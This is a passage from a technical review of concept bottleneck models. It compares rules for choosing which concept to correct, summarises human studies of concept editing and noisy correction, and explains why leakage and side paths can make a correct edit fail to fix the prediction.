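A user who doubts a prediction has to decide which concept to check. A model trained on CUB has 112 concepts and a label-free model for ImageNet has thousands, so a program has to suggest one. The top-contributing rule picks the concept that adds most to the predicted class's score. Most researchers working on this problem instead look for the concept whose true value would most improve the prediction, which is often a different one.

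Hoffmann and colleagues distinguish the policy, which picks the concept, from the strategy, which sets its new value. The three-way test compares three policies and always uses the same strategy, suppression. Studies of selection rules also compare policies, but they usually set the chosen concept to its true value from the dataset, so their "random" intervention differs from the one in the three-way test.

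### Random choice as a baseline

Uyterlinde and colleagues use random suppression as a control, so it should have no effect. When an oracle fills in a concept's true value instead, choosing the concept at random often helps. Random choice is then the baseline that a better selection rule has to beat.

For the invented picture of a locker room, the model's confidence in "server room" is 0.89, and of its four active concepts only "electrical equipment" is absent from the picture. If a program suppresses all four in random order, both classes end with a score of zero and a confidence of 0.50. If it instead fills in the true values, the confidence in "server room" ends at 0.27 and the model predicts "locker room". The order does not change the end point, so a selection rule can only change how quickly the prediction improves.

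*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) still uses random choice. It corrects randomly chosen groups of concepts and reports as a success that accuracy, averaged over five runs, rose with each additional group. In the three-way test, a strong response to random edits would have been a warning sign.

### Six selection rules

Shin and colleagues compared six rules. Each rule gives every concept a score $s_i$, and the oracle corrects the concepts from highest score to lowest. The activation $a_i$ is the model's probability that concept $i$ is present. Let $p$ be the model's class probabilities, and let $p^{i=0}$ and $p^{i=1}$ be the class probabilities after setting concept $i$ to 0 or 1.

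- Random choice draws each score from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.
- Uncertainty of the concept prediction favours activations close to 0.5: $s_i = 1/|a_i - 0.5|$.
- Contribution to the target adds up the size of a concept's contributions to all classes. With a linear final layer, this is $s_i = a_i \sum_j |W_{ji}|$.
- Expected change in the prediction averages over the two possible answers: $s_i = (1-a_i)\,D(p^{i=0}\,\|\,p) + a_i\,D(p^{i=1}\,\|\,p)$. Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.
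- Expected fall in uncertainty favours answers that should make the model surer of its class: $s_i = H(p) - (1-a_i)\,H(p^{i=0}) - a_i\,H(p^{i=1})$. The entropy $H$ is highest when all classes are equally likely.
- Largest error picks the concept furthest from its true value $c_i$: $s_i = |a_i - c_i|$. Nobody can use this rule in practice, because it requires the answers in advance.

The table applies the rules to the locker room. Scores are comparable only within a row.

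| Rule | Metal cabinets (present) | Electrical equipment (absent) | Row of doors (present) | Floor (present) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 2.5 | 3.3 | 10 | 10 |
| Contribution | 5.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Expected change | 0.007 | 0.138 | 0.042 | 0 |
| Expected fall in uncertainty | −0.002 | 0.020 | −0.029 | 0 |
| Largest error | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The contribution rule ranks the cabinets first, although the model predicts them correctly. The uncertainty rule ranks "floor" as high as "row of doors", even though "floor" has no weight for either class. Both expected-effect rules select the real mistake, "electrical equipment", but this was partly luck, since the model gave that concept only a 20% chance of being absent.

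Ranking concepts by the expected fall in uncertainty also has a drawback, because any new doubt counts as a loss, even doubt about a wrong prediction. This rule ranks the doors last, although confirming them would lower the confidence in "server room" to 0.79.

### How the rules compared

On CUB, Shin and colleagues had to correct 43 concepts to halve the error when they chose concepts at random, but only 12 when they chose the most uncertain ones first. Random choice is slow partly because few concepts are wrong. The CBMs that Koh and colleagues trained got about 3% of CUB's concepts wrong, or three to four per bird, so a random check would find a mistake about once in 30 tries.

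Nearly every rule beat random choice when the oracle corrected concepts one at a time. When it corrected whole groups, such as all wing colours together, halving the error took 11 of the 28 groups if they were chosen at random and 7 if they were chosen by uncertainty. Choosing by contribution did no better than random choice. The researchers had scored each group by averaging the scores of its concepts, and they suspect that this hides useful differences. A bird usually has one or two wing colours, so the near-zero scores of the other colours would lower the group's average even when one colour contributed strongly.

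These results date from 2023, and the ranking of the rules varied with the data and the training method. On the skin-disease images of SkinCon, expected change did best among the usable rules, but its lead over random choice was smaller than the leads on CUB. The expected fall in uncertainty did worse than random choice on CUB when the second stage was trained on predicted rather than true concepts. Choosing by uncertainty lost much of its advantage on very noisy synthetic data, probably because the concept predictions were so poor that the model's uncertainty no longer matched its errors.

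### Why a large contribution need not mean a mistake

A high activation increases a concept's contribution, but it also means that the model gives the concept a high probability of being present. Suppose two concepts both have a weight of 3 for the predicted class, and the model's probabilities are accurate. A concept with an activation of 0.95 contributes 2.85 and has a 5% chance of being absent. One with an activation of 0.55 contributes 1.65 and has a 45% chance of being absent. Among concepts with equal positive weights, the top-contributing one is therefore the least likely to have been detected by mistake.

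The rule also fails to select concepts that the model has missed. If the model gives "row of doors" an activation of 0.02 in a picture full of doors, the concept contributes almost nothing, so it ranks near the bottom of the list. None of the three-way test's conditions would correct this mistake, because suppression can only lower an activation.

Two other findings by Shin and colleagues fit this account. They let the program divide a fixed number of corrections among a batch of images, so that difficult images could get more. This helped most rules, including uncertainty, but made little difference to contribution. They attribute the small effect on contribution to the linear final layer, whose weights are the same for every image. A contribution score is therefore of little use for identifying which images need more corrections.

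They also varied how many concepts were absent from a typical synthetic example. Choosing concepts by contribution worked best when most were absent, because the prediction then depended on only a few concepts. It became less effective as the share of absent concepts fell towards half. This may explain why it beat random choice on CUB, where about 80% of concepts are absent. Even if the rule can't detect mistakes, it avoids the many concepts that the model has correctly scored near zero.

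The rule is easier to justify when the prediction is already known to be wrong, as in the three-way test. Something must have supported the wrong class, so the concepts that contributed most to it are more suspect than usual. But such a concept may be correct and only weighted too heavily, and outside an experiment, users rarely know which predictions are wrong.

### The cost of choosing and the cost of asking

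The better rules take more computation. Scoring concepts by expected change requires trying both values of every concept, which takes $2k+2$ passes through the second stage for $k$ concepts. Scoring by contribution takes the equivalent of three passes, and scoring by uncertainty takes one.

Human checking takes far longer than the computation. In the CUB experiment, the first stage took about 19 milliseconds per image and each pass through the second stage about 0.03 milliseconds, so the 226 passes for expected change add about 7 milliseconds. A crowdworker took about 0.7 seconds per concept. At that rate, 43 random checks take 30 seconds per image, and 12 checks chosen by uncertainty take 8 seconds. Over CUB's 5,794 test images, that is about 48 hours for random checks and 14 hours for checks chosen by uncertainty.

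Some questions also cost more than others. Shin and colleagues noticed that expected change tended to pick concepts that took people longer to label. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, built the price of an answer into their rule, called CooP. With $\kappa_i$ as the cost of asking about concept $i$ and $k$ as the currently predicted class, the score is

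$$s_i = \alpha\,H(a_i) + \beta\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}[p_k^{i=v}] - p_k\,\big| - \gamma\,\kappa_i.$$

The first term is the model's uncertainty about the concept. The second is the expected change in the class's probability, averaged over the possible answers $v$. The researchers rescaled each term and tuned the three weights on held-out data. For chest x-rays, they consulted medical experts and set costs of 1, 3 and 10 for easy, moderate and very difficult concepts. Taking cost into account gave better results for the same total cost. On CUB, combining uncertainty and influence worked better than using either alone.

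The second term can understate a concept's influence because rises and falls in confidence partly cancel before the rule takes the absolute value. In the locker room, confirming "electrical equipment" would raise the confidence in "server room" to 0.94, and rejecting the concept would lower it to 0.43. The average is 0.83, so the measured influence is only 0.06.

A more serious problem is that people may struggle with the same concepts as the model. In one example, CooP selected a bird's under-tail colour, which was in shadow, and its wing shape, which was hidden because the wings were folded. Chauhan and colleagues present these as sensible choices, since the model could infer the visible parts itself. But a person looking at the same photograph may not be able to label these concepts, whereas the oracle could because its labels describe the species. Part of the advantage of uncertainty-based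 rules on CUB may therefore come from answers that no real user could give.

### Newer rules

Joren, Marx and Ustun (2024), in *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards*, choose concepts for a model that declines to decide when it is unsure. Their score is

$$s_i = a_i(1-a_i)\,\big(p^{i=1}-p^{i=0}\big)^2,$$

where $p$ is the probability of one of two classes. It is high only if the model is unsure of the concept and the answer would make a large difference, and squaring prevents rises and falls from cancelling. The program compares scores across all undecided images and spends its budget where they are highest. In a task of recognising flycatchers, with a confidence requirement of 95% and a checking budget of 20%, the model decided 63.5% of cases after random checks and 84.6% after targeted ones.

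Skirzyński and colleagues adapted this score for their Sudoku task by dropping the square and dividing by the cost of each check. For the robots they used responsiveness, which is the probability that true answers about a set of concepts $S$ would change the predicted class:

$$\text{resp}(S) = \sum_{v} P(v \mid S)\;\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}^{\,v} \neq \hat{y}].$$

The sum runs over every combination of answers $v$, and $\hat{y}^{\,v}$ is the class predicted after filling them in. Unlike expected change, this measure does not count shifts in confidence that leave the predicted class the same. The program requests human input only if the highest responsiveness exceeds 0.2, so it also selects which images a person should see.

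This saves work, but it can miss confident mistakes. In the locker room, only a "no" to "electrical equipment" would change the prediction, and the model gives that answer a probability of 0.2. The responsiveness does not exceed the threshold, so the program would leave the wrong prediction unchanged.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning to Receive Help* that expected-change rules do not guarantee a shift towards the correct class, so a correction may make the prediction worse. They trained a model to choose which concepts to ask about by imitating an oracle that always picks the correction most helpful to the true class. The learned policy did at least as well as CooP and ran up to twice as fast.

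Their training also simulated corrections chosen by this policy and penalised mistakes more heavily if they remained after the corrections. After many corrections in random order, their model was more accurate than an earlier model trained with only randomly chosen corrections, even when an oracle chose the earlier model's order. So how a model learns to use corrections can matter more than which concept a person checks first.

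Knowing the true class makes selection much easier. Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, rank concepts by the weight for the true class times the distance between the activation and a target value. This ranking fixed predictions with fewer edits than ranking by the size of the weight alone. But for a linear model, the target is 1 if the concept's weight for the true class is positive and 0 otherwise, regardless of whether the concept is present in the image. The method finds a short list of edits that would produce a given class, which is useful for explaining a model but not for correcting a prediction when the true class is unknown.

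Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *SL-CBM*, repeated the comparison on CUB of choosing concepts at random, by uncertainty, by largest error and by contribution. Their model maps where each concept appears in the image. They added a rule based on how much confidence in the class rises when the model is shown only the mapped area, but it was a poor guide to which concepts to correct. Corrections improved only SL-CBM and made the two older models in the comparison worse, which changing the order of corrections cannot fix.

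All uncertainty-based rules treat an activation near 0.5 as a reason to ask a person about the concept. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) separate two possible causes of this uncertainty. If several concept predictors disagree, the model probably lacks knowledge, and this disagreement was associated with more prediction errors. A separate output estimates how ambiguous the image is, and it closely tracked disagreement among human annotators. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest collecting more training data when the model lacks knowledge and sending ambiguous images to people. For correcting a single concept, it may work better to ask people when the model lacks knowledge, because they can easily answer if the image is clear, while reviewers are likely to disagree about an ambiguous one.

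### What the top-contributing rule is good for

The top-contributing rule picks the concepts a prediction is most sensitive to, whether or not the model has them wrong. If the model is mistaken about a concept with a large contribution, the mistake is likely to matter. Unlike the uncertainty and expected-effect rules, this rule doesn't need activations that behave like probabilities, which is a practical advantage for models such as HypCBM, whose activation scale has no value that means "undecided".

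This makes contribution a reasonable way to shortlist concepts for a person to check, and the manual condition simulates something close to that. The person goes down the list, skips concepts that are in the picture and suppresses the first one that is absent. In the locker room, this takes two checks, one for the cabinets and one for the electrical equipment. Ranking by expected change would have put the electrical equipment first. Uyterlinde and colleagues count only the final edit and do not report how many concepts a person would have to check before making it. Counting those checks would show whether ranking by contribution makes good use of people's time.

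Checking the concepts that contributed most is useful even if all of them are in the picture, because the fault then probably lies in the weights or in a concept that the model missed.

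## What happens when people make the corrections

A selection rule can only suggest which concept to check. Someone must then look at the picture and answer correctly, and most experiments use an oracle for this. Real people make mistakes, overlook wrong concepts, and sometimes change a concept just to see how the model's output changes. The few studies with human participants suggest that people can often spot concepts that don't belong to a class. But correcting individual predictions helps them much less than the oracle experiments imply.

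### Thirty people prune a model

Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran the human experiment closest to the three-way test. They built nine classification tasks from MetaShift, a collection of photographs sorted by what else is in the picture. In each task, one class appeared in a different context in training than in testing. For example, every training photograph of a keyboard also showed a cat, but none of the test photographs did. A post-hoc CBM trained on these photographs may learn to treat "cat" as evidence for "keyboard".

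Thirty volunteer machine-learning practitioners and researchers edited the nine models. For each model, they saw the classification task and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the shifted class. They chose which concepts to prune, and the program set those weights to zero. Nobody told them which concept was misleading, and they saw no accuracy figures until they had finished all nine tasks. On average, they pruned 3.65 concepts and took 34 seconds per task.

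The researchers compared the volunteers' choices with three alternatives:

- Random pruning removed the same number of concepts, drawn from the same ten.
- Greedy pruning also removed the same number from the ten, each time choosing the concept whose removal raised test accuracy the most.
- Fine-tuning trained the model further on photographs from the test setting.

Greedy pruning and fine-tuning are oracles because they use test data that the volunteers never saw. The table gives accuracy on the shifted class as a percentage, averaged over the nine tasks.

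| Model | Unedited | Random pruning | User pruning | Greedy pruning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM | 62.0 | 60.4 | 71.9 | 74.0 | 82.4 |
| Hybrid post-hoc CBM | 64.2 | 62.2 | 73.6 | 76.6 | 85.6 |

For the plain post-hoc CBM, the volunteers achieved 83% of the gain from greedy pruning and about half of the gain from fine-tuning. All 30 volunteers raised the average accuracy over the nine tasks, but only eight improved the model on every task.

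The random condition is a stronger control here than in the HypCBM test because the volunteers and the random rule removed the same number of concepts from the same short list of heavily weighted ones. The volunteers had little information besides the concept names, so their advantage of 11.5 percentage points over random pruning is good evidence that the names were useful. However, the experiment had no equivalent of the top-contributing condition. Automatically pruning the three or four largest weights would have shown whether a program could do as well without reading the names.

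The volunteers also had an easier job than the person the manual condition simulates. They had to judge whether cats have anything to do with keyboards, without checking whether a particular photograph contained a cat. The researchers had already picked the class that needed repair. Because the edits were global, one good decision could improve many predictions.

Removing positive weights for "keyboard" can help a model recognise keyboards if photographs without a cat have a negative activation for "cat", because the positive weight on "cat" then counts against "keyboard". It can also help if the program scales up the remaining weights after pruning, as the researchers did when they pruned concepts they already knew to be misleading. In both cases, the model may also become more likely to mistake other objects for keyboards. The reported accuracies would not show this because they cover only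 the shifted class.

*[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) confirmed most of the original claims but did not reproduce the benefit of editing. In its version of the user study, the unedited model was 82.2% accurate. Accuracy fell to 73.3% after people pruned the model, 74.1% after random pruning and 74.7% after greedy pruning. Since even the greedy oracle lowered accuracy, these models probably had no misleading concepts worth removing. The volunteers therefore had little chance to help, but they also did no better than random choice.

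It is also unclear how well people without technical training would do. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) had a similar group of participants. In its six user sessions, computer science graduate students marked misleading concepts in two kinds of model, each trained on two datasets.

### Doctors and card players correct single predictions

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, had people make local edits instead. In their first study, 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs as malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. A CBM provided a second opinion based on 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and classified seven of the ten correctly. Participants could change each concept's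 value with a slider from 0 to 1, and the prediction updated immediately.

In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, each played 15 games of Blackjack. A model read the cards, scored concepts such as the value of the player's hand, and recommended a move. The researchers counted a move as correct if it matched a published strategy guide, whether or not the player won. Half the participants used a model that was 98.9% accurate in testing. The others used one that was 81.3% accurate, because its training cards had a different design for aces and sevens.

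Only 7 of the 12 experts and 23 of the 52 card players who had sliders ever used them. These participants changed two or three concepts on average in each case where they intervened.

The experts who used the sliders diagnosed 78.6% of the photographs correctly, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't use them. The table shows the percentage of correct moves in Blackjack. Some groups also had saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the picture that influenced a concept's score.

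| What the player had | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended move only | 84.6 | 78.1 |
| Move and concepts | 91.0 | 81.4 |
| Sliders, never used | 86.6 | 75.7 |
| Sliders, used | 83.8 | 84.3 |
| Sliders and saliency maps, sliders never used | 83.4 | 83.5 |
| Sliders and saliency maps, sliders used | 83.4 | 86.6 |

With the less accurate model, people who used the sliders made more correct moves than those who left them alone. With the more accurate model, they did no better or slightly worse. Each of the eight groups had only 13 people, who chose whether to use the sliders, and the overall difference between users and non-users was not statistically significant. People who could see the concepts but not change them did significantly better than those who saw only the recommended move.

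### Why better concepts did not bring better predictions

Furby and colleagues also measured how accurate the models' own predictions were after people had changed the concepts. This is the usual oracle experiment, except that people supply the concept values. In the skin study and with the less accurate Blackjack model, the accuracy of the concept values mostly improved or stayed the same. But the predictions improved only for the less accurate Blackjack model. The skin model's predictions were mostly no more accurate after the experts' changes, and the accurate Blackjack model's predictions got worse.

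"Manual, Top-Contributing and Random Concept Interventions" attributes this to a mismatch between the concepts people use and those the model uses. A dermatologist may correct a concept that matters for her diagnosis but has little influence on the model's. Consistent with this explanation, only 14 of the experts' 93 changes altered the predicted class, and only 29 of the 243 changes in Blackjack did.

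The explanation is less convincing for Blackjack, where the concepts appear to contain everything the strategy guide needs. A model with all the right values should usually recommend the right move, but people may have made only part of a correction. Some concepts are yes-or-no statements, such as whether the dealer's cards are worth 10. If the model predicts 9 when the dealer has 10, the player has to switch off one concept and switch on another. Making only the first change gives the model a combination that no real hand could produce.

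Many of the changes were probably not meant as corrections. The researchers counted a change as an error correction if the participant changed the concept only once and left it close to 0 or 1. By this measure, only 11 of the 84 changes to the accurate Blackjack model were corrections, compared with 72 of 159 for the less accurate one. People seem to have used most of the other changes to find out how the model worked. Entering a wrong value on purpose can teach a participant about the model, but it will look like a failed correction if the researchers score the resulting prediction.

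The accurate model also had little room to improve. If people edit its predictions without knowing which are wrong, accuracy rises only if the share of errors they correct is more than 88 times the share of correct predictions they make wrong. For the less accurate model, the ratio is about 4. So the same people could improve the less accurate model and harm the accurate one, even if they were no better at correcting the less accurate one.

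Changing concepts also affected how much people trusted the model. Blackjack players who used the sliders agreed with 77% of the model's initial recommendations and 83% of its final ones, but they did not play significantly better, which the researchers see as a sign of overtrust. The experts who never used the sliders agreed with the skin model 82% of the time, although it was right only 70% of the time. When experts did use them, they agreed with its first diagnosis less often, 66% of the time. Exploring the concepts may have made them more sceptical, but they may also have used the sliders because they already disagreed.

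### A larger study with fewer concepts

Bogani and colleagues criticise this work for its small groups and its use of sliders for yes-or-no concepts. They also point out that the expert study had no group working without concepts, so it cannot show what the concepts contributed. Their own studies had 705 participants, each of whom received one of four levels of support. Each person classified ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. A click switched a concept on or off.

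One study used the sparrow photographs described earlier. In the other, participants judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, with the help of concepts such as "time pressure" and "problem alert". The table gives the percentage of items that people classified correctly.

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Predicted class | 81 | 79 |
| Predicted class and fixed concepts | 83 | 82 |
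| Predicted class and editable concepts | 83 | 83 |

People who could edit the concepts gained at most one percentage point more than people who could only see them, and the difference was not significant in either study. This comparison measures the value of correction more directly than the Blackjack study does, because people were randomly assigned to the two groups.

In the sparrow study, participants were more accurate when they made corrections. They were right on 88% of the photographs where they changed a concept and 79% of the others. Leaving out people who never changed anything raised the accuracy of the group that could edit concepts from 83% to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the predicted class. More motivated participants may have been more likely to edit, which would explain part of this gain. Bogani and colleagues doubt that motivation explains all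 of it, because leaving out inactive participants made no difference in the email study.

Even the active participants accepted many of the model's mistakes, which are the cases that matter most for the three-way test. When the model misclassified a sparrow, they gave the right answer 65% of the time, compared with 60% for the whole editing group.

The email study suggests that vague concepts are harder to correct. Participants changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the correct ones, compared with 33% and 5% in the sparrow study, so they were worse at telling wrong concepts from correct ones. They were right about 82% of the emails on which they changed a concept and 83% of the others. People may reasonably disagree about whether an email creates "time pressure", and most participants already felt fairly confident about recognising fraud.

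### What happens when the corrector makes mistakes

Simulations can show how much accuracy is lost when corrections are sometimes wrong. Skirzyński and colleagues used a robot task to compare perfect corrections with those from a simulated expert and a language model, each right about 80% of the time. The simulated expert is a program that is equally accurate on every concept, and no human experts took part.

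The task had two versions. In the balanced version, many body parts influence a robot's type and both types are equally common. In the sparse version, only three body parts matter and 87.5% of the robots belong to one type. The table gives the percentage of robots that a standard CBM classified correctly when its concept list contained the relevant body parts. Without corrections, it classified 84.5% correctly in the balanced version and 83.9% in the sparse one.

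| Version | Concepts corrected per robot | Perfect | Simulated expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Up to 1 | 91.8 | 88.6 | 83.9 |
| Balanced | Up to 3 | 91.8 | 86.6 | 83.5 |
| Balanced | All | 92.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| Sparse | Up to 1 | 95.2 | 89.8 | 84.7 |
| Sparse | Up to 3 | 96.6 | 89.0 | 85.1 |
| Sparse | All | 97.3 | 90.6 | 87.5 |

With one correction per robot, the simulated expert achieved a little over half of the gain from perfect corrections in both versions. In the sparse results, though, the expert's 89.8% accuracy is only slightly better than the 87.5% from always guessing the common type, and one correction by the language model leaves the CBM below 87.5%.

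In the balanced version, the simulated expert's share of the gain from perfect corrections fell as it corrected more concepts, from 56% with one correction to 20% with all of them. The first correction goes to the concept most likely to change the prediction, which is often whether the robot has knees. The model only guesses at this concept, so an expert who is right 80% of the time improves on it. Later corrections probably replace values that the model had predicted with more than 80% accuracy. Testing with perfect corrections can't reveal this problem, because they never make a concept less accurate.

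With one correction, almost all of the language model's disadvantage against the simulated expert came from knees, which it judged correctly only half the time despite being given a sharper image than the CBM. Replacing only its answers about knees with the expert's raised accuracy after one correction from 83.9% to 88.5%. The reverse swap lowered the expert's result from 88.6% to 84.0%.

Real people may resemble the language model more than the simulated expert, because they may struggle with the same concepts as the CBM. If so, a person who is 80% accurate would be less useful than a simulated expert with the same accuracy.

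### When people are unsure

In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when people don't know the answer. They recruited 89 people online and had each describe two bird photographs from CUB. For each of 28 features, such as wing colour or beak shape, participants chose the options they found plausible and gave each one a probability. The researchers' models had consistently misclassified about half of the photographs.

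Most participants' probabilities matched their accuracy reasonably well, though a few were far off. The average looks better than it should because people correctly gave many rare options, such as purple, a probability of zero. People also tended to be too certain, so the options they rated unlikely were correct more often than they expected, and those they rated likely were correct less often. Some may have rounded to 0 or 100 to save effort.

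Some of the apparent errors were not real mistakes. The researchers compared the answers with labels averaged over each species, so a participant who accurately described an unusual bird could be counted as wrong. When the researchers checked the answers by hand, they also found genuine errors.

The researchers then used the answers to correct concept embedding models, which are relatives of the CBM that represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number. These corrections were much less useful than certain and correct ones, and some made a correct prediction wrong. This happened even when the researchers chose the concepts with an approximate oracle that looked for the most helpful correction.

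The original CUB labels show a similar problem. Annotators had marked how certain they were with words such as "guessing", "probably" and "definitely", and Collins and colleagues had to convert these words into probabilities. The number they chose for "probably" sometimes greatly affected accuracy after correction. Corrections were also less effective when the researchers spread an annotator's doubt over all the options, including ones the annotator might have ruled out. For example, a person who can't decide between a dagger-shaped beak and a pointed one may still be sure that it isn't round.

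Correcting concepts with labels combined across a whole species also gave markedly higher accuracy than correcting them with individual annotators' answers. The researchers deliberately exaggerated this gap by assuming that unsure annotators doubted every option. Still, the comparison shows one reason why the usual oracle results on CUB are so good. The oracle combines many people's judgements of many birds, which a single user looking at one photograph doesn't have.

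Training a model on uncertain concept labels made it better at handling uncertain answers, although too much uncertainty in training did harm. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) takes another approach, based on learning to defer, in which a system learns when to rely on its own prediction and when to rely on a person who may be wrong. In the robot task, such a system should learn to defer questions about knees to the simulated expert but not to the language model.

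### How far oracle results overstate human ones

An oracle's corrections can only make the concepts more accurate. Whether a person's changes do so depends on how many concepts are wrong to begin with. If a share $q$ of the concepts is wrong, changes at the rates from the sparrow study fix more concepts than they spoil only when

$$0.33\,q > 0.05\,(1-q),$$

which means that more than 13% of the concepts must be wrong. At the rates from the email study, the threshold is 29%.

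Koh and colleagues' bird CBMs get only about 3% of concepts wrong. If people changed correct and incorrect values at the rates seen in the sparrow study, about five out of six changes to these models would replace a correct value with a wrong one. People might well be more careful with a more accurate model, and some of the changes in the sparrow study may have been experiments. But a person who is clearly better than chance at spotting errors can still make a good model worse, because so few of its values are wrong to begin with.

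Which concepts people see also matters. If a selection rule showed them only concepts with a 40% chance of being wrong, about four out of five of their changes would be right at the same rates. This holds only if people can judge the selected concepts as well as the others, and the experiments with uncertain answers suggest that they often can't.

The gap between human and oracle corrections depends on the task. In the original pruning study, people came within about two percentage points of the greedy oracle, because they only had to decide which concepts made sense for a class. For corrections to individual predictions, the best human evidence is the study by Bogani and colleagues, in which letting people edit concepts added at most one point, while perfect corrections often add several points or more. Part of this difference comes from what the studies measure, since people who see the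 right concepts can reach the right answer without editing the model.

The manual condition of the three-way test is on the optimistic side of this gap. Suppose that suppressing the faulty concept would correct 300 of 1,000 mistakes. If people acted on a third of the faulty concepts, as in the sparrow study, they would correct about 100. HypCBM could keep its relative advantage over the LF-CBM if people could spot the errors equally easily in both models. Uyterlinde and colleagues could test this by showing people the misclassified images with their strongest concepts and letting them choose what to suppress.

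## Why a correct edit may fail to correct the prediction

A prediction may stay wrong even after a person finds the concept the model got wrong and enters its true value, without marking a part as absent when it is only hidden in the picture. In some models, the prediction gets worse. The causes lie in how the model learned to use its concepts, and the three-way test would reveal only some of them.

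### Extra information in the activations

The final layer usually receives a number for each concept rather than a yes-or-no answer, and these numbers can carry information about the class that the concept names don't cover. This is called leakage, and replacing a number by hand with the concept's true value erases the extra information.

Suppose a model has only one concept, "metal cabinets", and that every locker room and server room contains some. The true value is 1 for every picture, so it can't distinguish the two classes. But the model scores locker rooms at 0.95 and server rooms at 0.75, and the final layer learns to use the difference. If the log-odds of "locker room" are $20a - 17$, where $a$ is the concept score, the model classifies both kinds of room correctly with 88% confidence. When someone corrects a server room's score to 1, the log-odds rise from −2 to 3, and the model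 calls it a locker room with 95% confidence.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two stages, which differ in how much leakage they allow:

- In independent training, the second stage learns from the true concept values.
- In sequential training, it learns from the activations of a finished first stage.
- In joint training, both stages learn together by minimising the class loss plus $\lambda$ times the concept loss.

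A sequentially trained second stage can learn to exploit the difference between activations of 0.75 and 0.95, but an independently trained one can't, because that difference never appears in its training inputs. Joint training also lets the first stage adjust its activations to help predict the class, and a small $\lambda$ keeps the loss penalty for this small.

Koh and colleagues normally set $\lambda$ to 1 for the knee x-rays, but the model whose error rose slightly when it received the true concept values was a control with $\lambda$ set to 0.01. They did not measure this model's leakage, and its error may have risen only because its activations were poor measures of the concepts.

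Shin and colleagues saw the same effect on SkinCon, a dataset of skin-disease images. Corrections raised the error of every model whose second stage had learned from predicted concepts, regardless of the rule used to choose which concepts to correct. The jointly trained model already had a low error before any correction, which suggests that it used information missing from the true concept values. They suspect leakage but also point to the dataset's limited list of concepts.

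Leakage can also make accuracy fall partway through a series of corrections. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* reports pronounced dips of this kind for "soft joint" models, which are jointly trained and pass on unrounded activations. A likely reason is that a partly corrected image gives the final layer a mix of true values and leaky activations, which it never received in training. On AwA2, a dataset of 50 animal classes, the soft joint model was 87.6% accurate without corrections but averaged 84.8% over the sequence.

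The most direct evidence comes from a control in which Skirzyński and colleagues replaced models' answers about concepts with the same answers rounded, so any loss must come from the replacement itself. For a label-free model with concepts written by a language model, accuracy on the edited robots fell by 7.8 percentage points whether the model was given its own answers or the true ones. When CLIP labelled the concepts, accuracy fell by 11.3 points with the model's own answers and 14.7 points with the true ones. A CBM trained on true concept labels lost no accuracy with its own answers and gained 25.4 points with the true ones.

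The three-way test can't detect leakage and may even reward it. Suppose the one-concept model scores a server room at 0.95 and so mistakes it for a locker room. Subtracting 0.2 from "metal cabinets" gives the right answer, although the cabinets are in the picture. The manual rule would skip the cabinets, but a concept that is absent from both kinds of room can leak too, for example by scoring 0.3 in server rooms and 0.1 in locker rooms. Suppressing it would correct some locker rooms that the model mistook for server rooms, but it would also make the model misclassify many server rooms that it had recognised. The test would miss these new errors because it edits only images that the model got wrong. Repeating the manual edits on correctly classified images would reveal them, and the control with the model's own answers would show how many came from lost information.

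### Routes around the edited concept

Correcting a concept also has little effect if the same information reaches the class prediction another way. In the extreme case, a network predicts the concepts and the class as separate outputs, so editing a concept can't change the class. A side path like the one in the hybrid post-hoc model is a milder case. Koh and colleagues point out that such a path prevents clean edits to a single concept, because it may carry its own evidence about that concept.

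*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* tested how much the size of such a path matters. The bird models in this experiment had 22 of CUB's usual 112 concepts, plus unnamed variables for everything else. As the researchers corrected more concepts, prediction accuracy rose in the model with 20 unnamed variables but hardly changed in the model with 500, although the corrections improved the concept values about equally in both.

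The energy-based CBM (ECBM) has an unusual side path. It predicts the class from the image until someone makes an edit, and then switches to the concepts. When Skirzyński and colleagues gave it perfect corrections in the balanced robot task, its accuracy fell from 87.3% to 85.0% after up to one correction per robot, and reached 91.0% only after they had corrected every concept. ECBM scored close to zero on a published measure of leakage that uses only the concept activations, so a low leakage score does not guarantee that corrections will work.

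Even in a model without a side path, hidden information can reach the prediction through the other concepts. CBM training rewards an activation for predicting its concept but does not penalise it for containing anything else. Almudévar and colleagues measured this extra information on Shapes3D, a collection of images of simple objects whose properties are known exactly. They trained one small network to predict an object's orientation from the true concepts, and another to predict it from the true concepts plus the model's activations. Orientation was neither relevant to the model's task nor one of its concepts, but a CBM's activations removed 21% of the uncertainty about it, compared with 43% for an ordinary network and 41% for a vector-based concept embedding model (CEM).

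The amount varies widely between datasets. On CUB, the activations removed only 3.8% of the uncertainty about bird attributes that the researchers had left off the concept list. An ordinary network's activations removed the same share, so the concept layer had not filtered out any of this information.

### What deliberately wrong edits reveal

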